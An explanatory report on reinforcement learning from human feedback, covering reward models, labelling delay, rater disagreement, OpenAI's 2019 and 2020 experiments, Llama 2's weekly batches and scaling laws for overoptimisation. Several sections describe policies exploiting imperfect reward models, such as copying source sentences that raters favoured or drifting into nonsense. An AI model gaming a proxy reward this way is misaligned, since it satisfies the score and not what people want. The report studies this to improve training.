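# Reinforcement learning from human feedback: delay, scarce experts, uneven judgements and confidentiality

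## How human comparisons become a reward, and what each one requires

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its outputs. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program tries things, receives a numerical reward for each attempt and adjusts itself to earn more. Someone has to write the rule that computes the reward. A video game's score can serve as the reward, but for many tasks, such as writing a tactful email, nobody can write such a rule. Most people can still tell which of two emails is more tactful, and RLHF builds its reward from such comparisons.

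*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea to two 2011 papers on learning from preferences. The modern version dates from 2017, when researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents on people's choices between two short video clips. OpenAI applied the method to language models in 2019 and later used it to train ChatGPT.

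For a language model, the procedure has three steps, which developers often repeat. First, people called raters compare the model's responses. Developers then fit a second network, the reward model, to predict the results of those comparisons. Finally, they train the language model to write responses that the reward model scores highly. At this stage researchers call the language model the policy, a rule that turns a prompt into a response.

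### From a choice to a number

A comparison is one human judgement of which of two or more responses is better. It contains no number, and that is deliberate: Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, found in early experiments that people struggled to give consistent fine-grained scores. Reinforcement learning needs a number all the same. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952. It assumes that each response has a hidden score r and that the gap between two scores fixes the odds of a rater preferring one to the other:

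P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

If A and B have equal scores, the probability that A is preferred to B is 50%. If A scores 1 point more than B, it is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 73%, and a gap of 3 gives about 95%. Only the gap matters, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change the probabilities. Elo ratings in chess similarly use the difference in points between two players to predict how often the stronger one wins.

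Fitting the reward model uses this formula in reverse, to infer scores from the raters' choices. The network takes a prompt and a response and outputs a score. For each comparison, the training program uses the current scores to calculate the probability of the rater's choice, and the penalty is minus the logarithm of that probability. Suppose the network scores A higher than B by 1. The penalty is then 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B. The program adjusts the network's weights to reduce the average penalty, and after thousands of comparisons the network can score responses that no person has read.

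A comparison records which response the rater preferred, but not by how much. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) gives an example. Responses of type A are always worth 1 to the rater. Responses of type B are worth 10, but the rater recognises this only 40% of the time and otherwise judges them worthless. A wins 60% of the comparisons, so the reward model learns to favour A, although B is worth 4 on average even by the rater's own faulty valuation.

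### Why the policy does not train on people directly

A reward model is used because the policy writes too many responses during training for people to score each one. Ziegler and colleagues trained each policy on 2 million responses, using between 5,000 and 60,000 human comparisons. If each response took a minute to judge (a guess, for scale), judging all 2 million would take one person about 16 years of full-time work. The study with the video clips, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), called direct human reward "prohibitively expensive" for the same reason. With a reward model, its raters had to judge less than 1% of what the program did, which took between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time per task.

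The drawback of this saving is that the policy trains against an imitation of the raters. The imitation is good for the sort of response it was fitted on but may be badly wrong elsewhere, and reinforcement learning is very effective at finding responses that it overrates. Casper and colleagues report that language models often end up writing nonsense when nothing constrains them. Researchers call the general problem overoptimisation, which is training past the point where a higher predicted reward still means better responses.

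The standard brake is a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Instead of the plain score r, the policy receives

R = r − β log(π/ρ)

where π is the probability that the policy now gives to its response and ρ is the probability that the starting model gave to the same response. If training has made a response 7.4 times as likely as before, the logarithm is 2, and with β at 0.1 the response loses 0.2 from its score. Averaged over the policy's own responses, log(π/ρ) is the Kullback-Leibler or KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved. Its unit is the nat, which simply means that the logarithm is the natural one. A larger β keeps the policy closer to home.

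Ziegler and colleagues used the penalty both to keep the policy where r is valid and to preserve some variety in the responses. In tasks where they asked raters to judge only style, it also kept the text coherent and on topic.

The penalty cannot make the scores more accurate. For that, developers need on-policy data, meaning judgements of responses from the current version of the model or one close to it. Lambert (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that the term is used more loosely here than in the rest of reinforcement learning, where it means data from the latest version. Lambert also acknowledges that the need for such data is not well documented. Most of the evidence comes from companies' accounts of their training, which describe several rounds of fresh comparisons, and from research in which data from the model itself worked better than public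 collections of other models' responses.

### One comparison, from prompt to reward

InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, is the best-documented example of this process. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) includes sample prompts to show what customers were asking, one of which is a request for five ideas on regaining enthusiasm for one's career. A customer types such a request into the Playground, OpenAI's web page for trying out models, where OpenAI repeatedly notifies users that it may train on their data. OpenAI filters the training prompts for personally identifiable information. The model writes four to nine responses, and one of about 40 contractors reads the prompt and ranks the responses.

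Ranking lets a contractor produce many comparisons from one reading of the prompt. Four responses yield 6 pairs, and nine yield 36. These pairs are worth less than the same number of separate comparisons because they overlap heavily. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled them in as independent examples, the overlap made the reward model overfit, so they had to process each prompt's pairs together. The reward model's training set covered 33,000 prompts ranked in this way. The policy was then trained on 31,000 prompts without human labels, with the reward model scoring every response.

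Four constraints on the contractor's part in this limit what RLHF can do: delay, scarce experts, uneven judgements and confidentiality. This report measures the later cases against them.

**Delay.** The labelling delay is the time between a model producing a response and a human judgement of it reaching training. Christiano and colleagues' raters answered in 3 to 5 seconds because they were watching clips of a second or two. Written answers take longer to read, and commercial vendors commonly deliver their raters' work in weekly batches. Training can continue in the meantime, which Kaufmann and colleagues treat as a mark of practical RLHF. But the reward model was fitted to an earlier version of the policy, so its scores become less reliable the longer training continues without new comparisons. According to Casper and colleagues, developers who refresh the comparisons too often waste information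 in the ones they have, while refreshing them too seldom lets the policy drift into regions where the scores are unreliable.

**Expertise.** Nearly anyone can form a view on career advice, but a prompt about a drug interaction or a proof in topology needs a rater with professional knowledge of the subject. OpenAI said it aimed to select InstructGPT contractors who were sensitive to the preferences of different groups and good at spotting harmful text, which is a different qualification. Experts are also scarce, and Lambert writes that buyers have to book work in mathematics and coding weeks ahead. Knowledge may not be enough on hard material. Casper and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment by Saunders and others in which people checking a model's summaries missed more than half of the critical errors, even with no time limit.

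**Uneven judgements.** A rater may choose the worse response through haste or a misreading, and two careful raters may still disagree. Consistency is usually measured by the agreement rate, which is how often two raters give the same answer to the same comparison. It was 72.6% for the InstructGPT contractors, and Casper and colleagues found rates from 63% to 77% across three well-known projects. The 73% in the Bradley-Terry example is the chance that a single rater prefers A. Two raters who each independently have that chance will agree only about 61% of the time, so an agreement rate near 73% implies a larger typical score gap, of about 1.6.

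Agreement among raters is also weak evidence that they are right, because they can share a mistake. When they disagree, they may simply have different tastes, but a single reward model has to treat that difference as noise, so it learns the majority's preference. Christiano and colleagues allowed crudely for plain error by assuming that 10% of answers were random, which caps the predicted probability of any preference at 95%. A subtler problem in the career example is that the contractor is not the person who wanted the advice. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that a labeller may misread what the user meant.

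**Confidentiality.** Someone has to read the prompt to judge the response. OpenAI left out data from customers who were using its models in their own products, and it filtered out personal information. Its stated reason for the filter was to keep the model from learning sensitive customer details, which is a separate concern from what the contractor sees. A filter can remove names and phone numbers, but if someone asks for help because they are miserable at work, the contractor has to know that to judge the response. Confidentiality limits feedback most where it would be most useful, such as on medical questions or a company's unreleased code.

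### Which of these problems can better practice fix?

Casper and colleagues wrote the standard survey of RLHF's weaknesses in 2023, when the method dominated the final training of chatbots. They separate tractable problems, which better practice within RLHF can address, from fundamental ones, which would take a method that is no longer RLHF to overcome. They call the distinction soft, and the constraints above include problems of both kinds. Careless mistakes are tractable, since better working conditions and quality checks reduce them, and so is the timing of fresh comparisons. People's inability to judge very difficult work is fundamental. The survey's list of problems doesn't include raters reading private material.

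The survey also classes "an inherent cost/quality tradeoff" in collecting feedback as fundamental, because diverse, high-quality examples, such as long conversations, take more effort to obtain and budgets are finite. This is hard to dispute, but it would be true of almost any paid work, and it leaves open how steep the trade-off is. Developers can improve the trade-off by, for example, having people rank nine responses at a sitting, which gets more out of each reading than comparing two. But a developer with a fixed budget still has to choose between many quick judgements and fewer careful ones, even though Lambert speaks of budgets of hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars. Casper and colleagues expected this pressure to push companies towards free data from their own users, with a risk of bias and deliberate sabotage.

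### Human comparisons beside other rewards

Since 2023, human comparisons have no longer been the only source of reward. Lambert now describes RLHF as "just one piece of post-training", the name for everything developers do to a language model after its initial training on large amounts of text. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) lists RLHF with two other sources of reward. A program can check the response when a task has a definite answer, as in mathematics and much of coding, and a language model can grade responses to open-ended tasks against a list of written criteria. Developers often combine these rewards with RLHF in one training run. According to Lambert, the last stage of training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model released in 2025, combined automatic checks on reasoning problems with reward models for general preferences.

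Some developers have also dropped the reward model. Direct preference optimisation, introduced in 2023, trains the policy directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. This simplifies the engineering, but someone or something still has to pick the better response, so all four constraints remain when people do the judging.

The mix of human and AI preferences behind the newest models is not public, so it is hard for outsiders to tell how much of the judging people still do. Lambert reports that AI-generated preferences perform about as well as human ones in academic studies, but that the leading companies still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage.

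## OpenAI's 2019 experiment: waiting for labels during training

Labelling delay hardly mattered when Christiano and colleagues trained simulated robots and Atari players in 2017. Raters answered within seconds, so a hopping robot could learn to do backflips from 900 comparisons in under an hour. Human judgement was also cheap. The team estimated that 5,000 comparisons for an Atari game took about 5 hours, which would cost $36 at the US minimum wage, while a day of training on a rented machine cost about $25.

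The policy, the raters and the reward model all worked at the same time. If anything, it was the raters who might have to wait. The researchers warned them that the server might run out of clips, and told them to wait a minute and refresh the page if it did. The closest problem to delay was that contractors worked at uneven rates, which could concentrate their labels (the recorded choices) in a narrow range of game situations. Christiano and colleagues list this as one possible reason human feedback did slightly worse than simulated feedback on some games.

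Christiano and colleagues also tested offline collection, in which all the labels come at the start, using simulated raters who always preferred the clip with the higher game score. In Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so it played endless rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. The reward model had been trained only on early play and captured only part of what makes play good. The researchers concluded that human feedback generally has to be collected online, with labels arriving as the policy changes.

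Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, had dealt with a much shorter delay, the rater's own reaction time. In their system, TAMER, a person watches a program act and presses one key to approve and another to disapprove. This was easy in Tetris, where the program placed less than one piece a second. But in Mountain Car, where a car rocks back and forth to climb out of a valley, the program acted about every 150 milliseconds, so by the time the person pressed a key, the action they were judging had already ended. Knox and Stone assumed that people never react in under 0.2 seconds and, for this task, that any delay from 0.2 to 0.6 seconds was equally likely. They divided the credit for each keypress on that basis, so if the person presses a key just as an action ends, that action gets no credit, the one before it gets 25%, and the two before that get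 37.5% each.

Comparisons avoid this problem because the system stores each choice with the clips or responses it refers to, so a label that arrives an hour late is still matched to the right response. But the policy may no longer write responses like that one, which would make the label less useful, though still correct.

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018), the policy and the raters took turns. The policy trained for a fixed number of steps, a rater labelled clips of its recent play, and the reward model trained on those labels before the policy continued. A full run used 500 labels at the start and 6,300 during training. In most of the experiments, a program generated the labels from the game's true score, so taking turns added almost no time, but it would add time if people had to read text and label it.

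### Keeping 1,000 questions in the queue

Ziegler and colleagues trained a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, OpenAI's language model at the time, on four tasks: continuing a passage from a book in a happy style, continuing one with vivid physical description, summarising news articles and summarising Reddit posts. Scale AI, a data-labelling company, sent each text and four responses to freelancers, who chose the best response. According to OpenAI's 2019 blog post *Fine-tuning GPT-2 from human preferences*, a label typically came back about 30 minutes after the model had written the responses. This is several hundred times the 2017 figure of 3 to 5 seconds, which covers only the time a rater took to answer.

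For online collection, the team had to decide how many labels the policy needed at each point in training. They used this schedule:

l(n) = N₀ + (N − N₀)(1 − (1 − n/Nπ)²)

The number of responses the policy has trained on so far is n, and Nπ is the total for the run, 2 million. N₀ is the number of labels collected before the policy starts training, and N is the number collected by the end of the run. The result, l(n), is the number of labels that must arrive before training continues to response n. Offline collection is the special case where N₀ equals N.

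Suppose N₀ is 15,000 and N is 60,000. Halfway through training, n/Nπ is 0.5, so the last bracket is 1 − 0.25, or 0.75. The schedule then requires 15,000 + 0.75 × 45,000 = 48,750 labels. The table gives rounded figures for the rest of the run.

| Share of training completed | Labels required | New labels since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 15,000 | – |
| 25% | 34,700 | 19,700 |
| 50% | 48,750 | 14,100 |
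| 75% | 57,200 | 8,400 |
| 100% | 60,000 | 2,800 |

Most of the labels come early. Christiano and colleagues had also slowed their labelling as training went on, because the reward model has to be good from the start but still needs some later labels to stay accurate as the policy changes. The same reason probably applies here.

Training paused whenever fewer than l(n) labels had arrived. To make pauses rarer, the system kept its requests 1,000 ahead of the schedule, so the raters always had at least 1,000 questions to work on. The policy still didn't get far ahead of its raters. In the example, the schedule begins at one label for every 22 responses, so a lead of 1,000 labels covers about 22,000 responses, or 1% of the run. By halfway, the schedule has slowed to half its initial rate, and the same lead covers 2%.

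The lead also limits how fast training can go. With 1,000 questions in the queue and a half-hour wait for each answer, labels arrive at about 2,000 an hour, so the 45,000 labels collected during training would take at least 22 hours however fast the computers were. A longer queue would speed this up if Scale could find enough raters, but each label would then describe an older version of the policy.

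Labels also had to wait until the reward model was next retrained. OpenAI trained it once before policy training began and retrained it 19 times during the run, at evenly spaced label counts. Each time, training started from the original language model and made one pass through all the labels collected so far. In the example, retraining happened about every 2,300 labels. At 2,000 labels an hour, a label that just missed one retraining would wait more than an hour for the next, longer than Scale took to return it.

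### Did the fresh labels help?

Collecting labels during training made no measurable difference to the style tasks. Ziegler and colleagues had three raters compare continuations of each of 1,024 book excerpts, and counted the majority's choice. With 5,000 labels for each policy, the offline policy, trained on labels collected beforehand, beat the online policy 50% of the time on happy text and 48% on descriptive text. An offline policy with 20,000 labels was hardly better than one with 5,000. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that style needs little data, and point to earlier work in which a language model learned to classify sentiment from very few examples.

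For summaries, by contrast, the online policy beat the offline one on 64% of Reddit posts and 65% of news articles when each had 60,000 labels. The paper's introduction gives 71% for Reddit, but the full table of results gives 64%, which is the safer figure to use. Ziegler and colleagues also noticed that the offline policy often wrote inaccurate summaries.

The 64% figure is based on about 1,000 articles, which gives a sampling error of only about 1.5 percentage points. A different selection of articles would therefore probably give a similar result, but a different training run might not. In the same table, the online policy with 60,000 labels beat the one with 30,000 on only 40% of Reddit posts. The extra labels are unlikely to have made the summaries worse, so chance differences between training runs can probably shift these results by 10 points or more. The team also calculated ROUGE,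 a score for how many words and phrases a summary shares with a reference summary. Online collection was ahead by 3 points on news but by only 0.1 on Reddit, and Ziegler and colleagues warn that the gap on news may be largely noise.

Online collection probably helped with summaries, since it did better on both datasets and the Pong result also favours it. But the size of the benefit is very uncertain. The experiment also didn't test the main advantage of offline collection, which is that raters can take their time. The team had expected online collection to be crucial, so they asked Scale for the same fast turnaround on the offline labels.

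### What the fast turnaround cost

Scale had to change its usual quality checks to return subjective judgements so quickly. A few trusted raters first answered a large set of questions, and Scale kept the questions on which several of them agreed. It mixed these into the freelancers' work as tests, estimated each freelancer's reliability from the answers, and dropped those who did badly.

Using test questions to check raters had two weaknesses when labels fed straight into training. Finding a bad rater takes several test questions, and by then the reward model might already have trained on some of that person's labels. The test questions also used responses from the original model, so they looked just like the real questions at first, but as the policy changed, a rater could in principle learn to tell them apart and take care only over the tests. Ziegler and colleagues report that they often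 discovered drops in quality only after a run had finished, sometimes well after.

To measure label quality, two of the researchers answered 100 questions per task that five raters had already answered. The table shows how often two people chose the same one of four responses.

| Who is compared | Happy continuations | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Two random choices | 25% | 25% |
| Two raters | 38% | 46% |
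| A researcher and a rater | 44% | 38% |
| Two researchers | 62% | 61% |

These agreement rates are much lower than the 72.6% for InstructGPT's contractors, but two people choosing at random also agree less often with four options (25% of the time) than with two (50%). One way to adjust for this is to count chance as 0 and perfect agreement as 100. The raters then score 17 on happy text and 28 on summaries, the researchers score 49 and 48, and InstructGPT's contractors score 45. Much of the disagreement between raters was therefore avoidable, but even researchers who knew exactly what they wanted often disagreed. Rater error also raises the number of labels needed, which makes any delay worse.

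On Reddit summaries, the raters agreed with one another more often than with the researchers. This could be chance, since any figure involving a researcher has a margin of error of about 5 points. It could also mean that the raters shared a shortcut, and the trained policies' behaviour suggests they did. The online policy copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit and 98% of the time on news. Raters preferred its summaries to the human-written ones on 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. On both datasets, they liked the first three sentences of the source even more than the policy's summaries.

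Copying has the advantage that a sentence taken from an article is usually true. The researchers checked 30 of each model's summaries from each dataset, and found 26 of the online policy's Reddit summaries and 29 of its news summaries accurate, compared with 6 on each dataset for the original model. The instructions told raters to penalise false statements and didn't mention copying. But raters preferred copied sentences even to the human-written summaries, which the researchers considered accurate and better at conveying the main point, so accuracy doesn't explain the preference. OpenAI's explanation was that raters wanted to work quickly, and could do so with the rule "if the summary copies, then select it".

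Ziegler and colleagues say they failed to catch this because online collection had made quality control harder. That seems fair, but the delay requirement wasn't the only cause, because better instructions would have helped at any speed. Some of the raters' choices may also have been right. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), an OpenAI follow-up with much closer supervision, found that raters still preferred the first three sentences of a news article to the human-written summary. This time the researchers checked and generally agreed with them. On Reddit, however, the better-supervised raters judged copying poorly, so the 2019 result there looks much more like a failure of quality control.

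### The sign-flip bug

Online collection also made the software harder to work with. Collecting labels, training the reward model and training the policy all depended on one another, so a bug in one could ruin the whole run. The team often had to switch back to offline training and test one part at a time to find the fault.

One bug in OpenAI's experiment came from a reorganisation of the code that reversed the sign of the reward. The policy normally trains on R = r − β log(π/ρ), the score minus the penalty. The bug reversed the sign of R, but it also reversed the sign of the penalty within R, so the two reversals cancelled for the penalty and the policy trained on −r − β log(π/ρ). It therefore learned to produce the responses that raters would like least, while still writing fluent English. If only the sign of R had been reversed, the policy would have earned a bonus for abandoning ordinary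 language, which would usually produce gibberish.

The task was to continue passages in a happy style, and the instructions told raters to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative. The policy soon wrote only sexually explicit text, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep at the time and discovered the problem only when training had finished.

Ziegler and colleagues suggest that something like Toyota's Andon cord, which any assembly-line worker can pull to stop production, would have prevented this by letting any rater halt the run. This works only if raters see what the policy is writing while it trains, which favours online collection. With a half-hour delay, a rater could have raised the alarm long before morning. If raters see nothing until the run is over, the developers have to watch the output themselves or write a program to monitor it.

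### Why they chose batches

Although online collection produced better summaries, Ziegler and colleagues decided against it for their future work and proposed a middle ground. Developers would collect a large batch of labels on the current policy's responses, train the reward model on them, and keep it fixed while the policy trains. They would then repeat the process with the new policy. Each batch can take much longer than half an hour, which leaves time to find bad raters before their labels do any harm, and engineers can work on one part of the system at a time. Because human labels are expensive, there will never be very many of them, so it is easy to retrain the reward model on all of them each time.

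Stiennon and colleagues adopted this approach for Reddit summaries the next year. They call it offline, although they alternated between sending out batches of comparisons and retraining. They used the extra time to train raters on questions with known answers, discuss hard cases in a shared chat room and hold video calls about disagreements. Raters also wrote down what they took each summary to mean before seeing the post, which exposed ambiguities that are easy to miss after reading it. Raters were paid by the hour, so they earned nothing extra by rushing.

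In choices between two summaries, these raters agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. On the scale where chance is 0, the agreement between raters and researchers is 54, compared with 17 for Reddit summaries in 2019. Stiennon and colleagues changed so much at once that batches can't explain all of the improvement, but this much supervision seems hard to fit into a half-hour turnaround. The supervision also took thousands of hours of raters' time and a good deal of the researchers' own.

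With a fixed reward model, overoptimisation limits how long training can continue between batches of labels. Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of policies against one reward model, letting each move further from the starting point than the last. Raters liked the summaries more at first and then less, and eventually the reward model's predictions were negatively correlated with the raters' preferences.

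In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues tested how fresh the data needs to be. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on its own responses and varied how often they updated the copy that wrote them. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the model got 54% right if the copy never changed, and between 57% and 59% if they updated it anywhere from every step to every 100 steps. Open-ended instructions showed a similar pattern with updates every 5 or 10 steps. These results partly support the 2019 choice of a middle ground. They show that slightly old responses do little harm, but not how quickly a reward model goes out of date, because the rewards came from an automatic checker or a fixed reward model.

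The strongest recent case for online collection is that it needs far fewer labels. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026), Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind updated both the reward model and a 9-billion-parameter policy after every 64 choices. For each prompt, the policy generated 16 responses, and the system collected a choice between the two for which the reward model's prediction was least certain. With fewer than 20,000 choices, this method matched offline training on 200,000. Collecting the choices in rounds of 25,600 also did much better than offline training. Shorter rounds help more, but each round requires retraining both models from scratch.

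A tenfold saving could pay for a lot of supervision, especially if the raters are experts. But this study simulated the raters with a larger model, which answered immediately and took no shortcuts. Using human raters would bring back both problems from 2019. Collecting 20,000 choices in batches of 64 takes 313 rounds. If training paused for half an hour each round, the waiting would total six and a half days. At one round a week, the pace at which Meta bought comparisons for its Llama 2 model, they would take six years.

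## Llama 2: human preferences bought in weekly batches

Meta released the chatbot Llama 2-Chat in July 2023. It is far behind current models, but Meta's purchase of human comparisons for it is still the best-documented large purchase of this kind. *Llama 2* (2023), the paper published with the model, reports 1,418,091 comparisons, about 24 times as many as OpenAI collected for its largest 2019 runs. They arrived in weekly batches, 14 in all, much as Ziegler and colleagues had recommended. The first batch had 5,561 comparisons and the last had 249,356. The last three weeks supplied 45% of the total because Meta had taken on more raters and the raters had become faster with practice.

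Each rater wrote a prompt, read two responses and chose the better one. OpenAI had asked InstructGPT's contractors to rank up to nine responses per prompt, but Meta used two because it wanted as many different prompts as possible. Since the raters wrote the prompts themselves, they didn't have to read anything private from Meta's users. But invented prompts may differ from what people really ask.

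Raters also recorded how much better their choice was, from "significantly better" down to "negligibly better" or unsure. Meta used these ratings to train its two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety. It subtracted a margin from the gap between the two responses' scores before calculating the penalty, for example 3 points for "significantly better" and 0 for "negligibly better", so the model needed a wider gap on clear preferences to get the same penalty. The margin only raised the helpfulness model's accuracy (how often it scored the rater's choice higher) from 62.5% to about 63%. The final version was right on 81% of the clearest comparisons but only 55% of the closest ones, where guessing would give 50%.

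### Five versions in fourteen weeks

As the batches came in, Meta trained five successive versions of the chatbot, RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5. Up to V4, Meta used only rejection sampling, in which the model generates several responses to each prompt and is trained on the one the reward model scores highest. After that, Meta added proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the standard reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF.

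Each improvement changed the kind of response the chatbot wrote. *Llama 2* states that a reward model's accuracy "can quickly degrade" on responses unlike those it has seen, so the team collected comparisons of the newest version's responses before training the next one. The paper supports the accuracy claim with earlier research rather than its own measurement, so it is unclear how quickly the accuracy fell.

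Meta needed less time for a PPO run than for collecting a weekly batch of human preferences. A run on the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, took 200 to 400 steps of about 330 seconds each, or between 18 and 37 hours. Meta could have completed at least four of these runs, one after another, between two deliveries.

The comparisons also became harder as the chatbot improved. Raters more often had to choose between two good responses, and the share of "negligibly better" or unsure answers rose sharply. Meta collected the most comparisons when the responses were closest in quality. Even so, the reward models were still improving with more data when collection ended.

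Older responses were still useful, however. Meta trained V3 only on responses from V2, and V3 became worse at writing rhyming poems. Adding the best responses from all the earlier versions fixed this. A good poem is still a good training example when the model that wrote it is out of date, although a reward model fitted only to old responses may misjudge new ones.

When people compared the finished 70-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat with the ChatGPT of the time, they preferred Llama 2-Chat on 36% of prompts and called 31.5% a tie. Meta checked for overoptimisation by scoring its models with a second reward model trained on a variety of public data. Meta found no sign of it and suggested that the frequent updates might be the reason.

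### How far old labels can take a policy

To find out what happens without such updates, researchers need to know how good the responses really are throughout training, but asking people at every stage would be very expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the people with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project, which they called the "gold" model, and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 comparisons, and the researchers trained other reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those labels. They then trained policies against these smaller models and tracked how the gold model scored the policies' responses.

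The gold score rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning, it closely followed this formula:

R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

R is the true reward, which starts at zero for the original policy, and d is the square root of the KL divergence. The constant α sets how strongly the true reward rises as the policy moves, and β sets how strongly the reward model's errors reduce it. Both constants depend on the reward model and its data.

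Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.4. These values are only for illustration.

| KL divergence (nats) | d | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 2.2 | 1.52 |
| 20 | 4.5 | 1.79 |
| 50 | 7.1 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 0.79 |
| 148 | 12.2 | 0.00 |
| 200 | 14.1 | −0.84 |

The reward peaks where the slope of the curve, α − β − β ln d, is zero. There ln d = 1.5, so d is about 4.5 and the KL divergence is about 20 nats. The reward returns to zero when ln d = α/β = 2.5, at about 148 nats. A policy that trains past 20 nats on the same labels gets worse, and beyond 148 nats it is worse than it was before training. Meanwhile, the imitation reward model's score, normally the only one a developer would see, keeps rising.

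Gao and colleagues also found that, without a KL penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grows roughly in proportion to the number of steps. Whatever the values of α and β, the reward returns to zero at about 2.7 times the d at which it peaks. A run that does best after 100 steps would therefore have lost all its gains by about step 270.

The formula would be hard to use for deciding when to stop, because the peak is very sensitive to β. Lowering β from 0.4 to 0.3 in the example moves the peak from 20 nats to 106. In these experiments, the KL penalty made the policy stop moving earlier, but at any given divergence the gold score was no better than without the penalty. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

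New labels should help much more. If a developer covers the same total distance in k equal rounds and fits a new reward model to fresh labels before each one, the formula predicts an extra reward of β d ln k. In the example, a single round of length d = 12.2 ends with a reward of zero. Two rounds of half that length end at about 3.4, nearly twice the maximum for a single round.

Gao and colleagues derived this prediction but did not test it. They assumed that α and β stay the same in every round and that distances add up across rounds, and they expected the formula to fail for very short rounds. Constant values look optimistic given Meta's experience, because its later comparisons were between responses closer in quality, so each label probably gave the reward model less information.

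### What the gold model can and cannot show

A gold model can score any number of responses at almost no cost, so Gao and colleagues could test their formulas on large samples. One formula was for best-of-n sampling, where the policy stays fixed and the reward model picks the best of n responses. They fitted it to data up to n = 1,000, and it still predicted the results well at n = 60,000.

The experiment measures the gap between a reward model and the source of its labels. It cannot show the second gap that arises with human raters, between their labels and what people actually want. The gold model always preferred the response with the higher gold score, so its labels had no errors caused by haste or by mistakenly favouring copied sentences, as OpenAI's raters probably did in 2019. The reward models trained on those labels belonged to the same GPT-3 family as the gold model and may have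 shared some of its errors, which would make them look more reliable than reward models trained on human labels. The shape of the curve is probably a better guide to real training than any particular number of nats.

The same shape appears in methods that have no separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied the formula to methods such as direct preference optimisation, using GPT-4 to judge quality. The formula fitted the win rates with about half the error of a simple quadratic curve.

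A larger set of labels also helps, but slowly. Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance, and that more data improved the gold score after that. They couldn't find a neat rule for how much, but *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes one. In its theory, the best achievable reward is roughly proportional to the square root of either the KL divergence or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. Ten times as many labels would therefore support only about 2.3 more nats of KL divergence.

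Aouad and colleagues tested the part about labels with between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, all simulated by a 70-billion-parameter reward model. The square-root-of-logarithm curve explained 97% to 99% of the variation in peak reward when the labels had no noise, and about 95% or 96% when noise had changed a third of them. On the smallest reward model, a plain logarithm fitted about equally well, so the exact curve is uncertain. They used best-of-n sampling and reweighted stored responses, but have not yet tried the rule with human labels or with a policy in training. If the rule is roughly right, a developer with hundreds of thousands of comparisons would gain little from buying more of the same kind. The theory assumes that whoever picks the pairs knows nothing about the rewards, so it doesn't rule out better results from choosing pairs carefully.

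### A vendor contract in 2026

Developers who want fresh human labels usually buy them from data companies. According to Lambert, a fairly small contract costs about $500,000 and might run for six weeks, with weekly deliveries. The buyer and vendor calibrate the work in the first weeks, and the buyer should expect to discard a larger share of the early batches because of quality problems. Later batches are bigger, and by the fourth or fifth week the data should be visibly improving the model.

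A team that is new to buying preference data may not have its training and evaluation software ready, so it can't tell the vendor what to change. The deliveries continue anyway, and the team pays for judgements of a model it has little confidence in. Data that the team can't use straight away often goes out of date. Lambert thinks developers have probably wasted millions of dollars on comparisons that never contributed to a finished model, and regards this as a normal cost of the business.

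Weekly delivery can make a label a week old, compared with half an hour in OpenAI's 2019 experiment, and scheduling adds to the delay. Buyers have to book raters for mathematics and coding weeks in advance, before they can know which version of the model will most need judging. If the new version is late, the team can't easily postpone, because the vendor has planned its workforce weeks or months ahead. The team may then have to choose between labels for the wrong version and no labels for several weeks.

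New customers have the least control over this. Vendors give priority to large budgets and well-known names, and Lambert reports that some vendors delivered what they had agreed to only after the customer threatened legal or financial action.

### Choosing which responses to compare

Buyers can also try to learn more from each label. Asghari and colleagues achieved their tenfold saving partly in this way. In their example, a prompt asks whether a comment about the water in vegetables is positive or negative. A rater's choice between "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." is nearly worthless, while a choice between "positive" and "Neutral." is much more informative.

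To find useful pairs automatically, the researchers attached 100 small networks to one reward model, each with different random starting weights. The system looks for pairs on which the networks give very different probabilities that one response will win. If people find a pair evenly matched, the networks can all learn to predict 50%, and the system then has no reason to select it because their predictions no longer differ. In principle, this could save a developer from collecting many of the comparisons between evenly matched responses that filled Meta's later batches.

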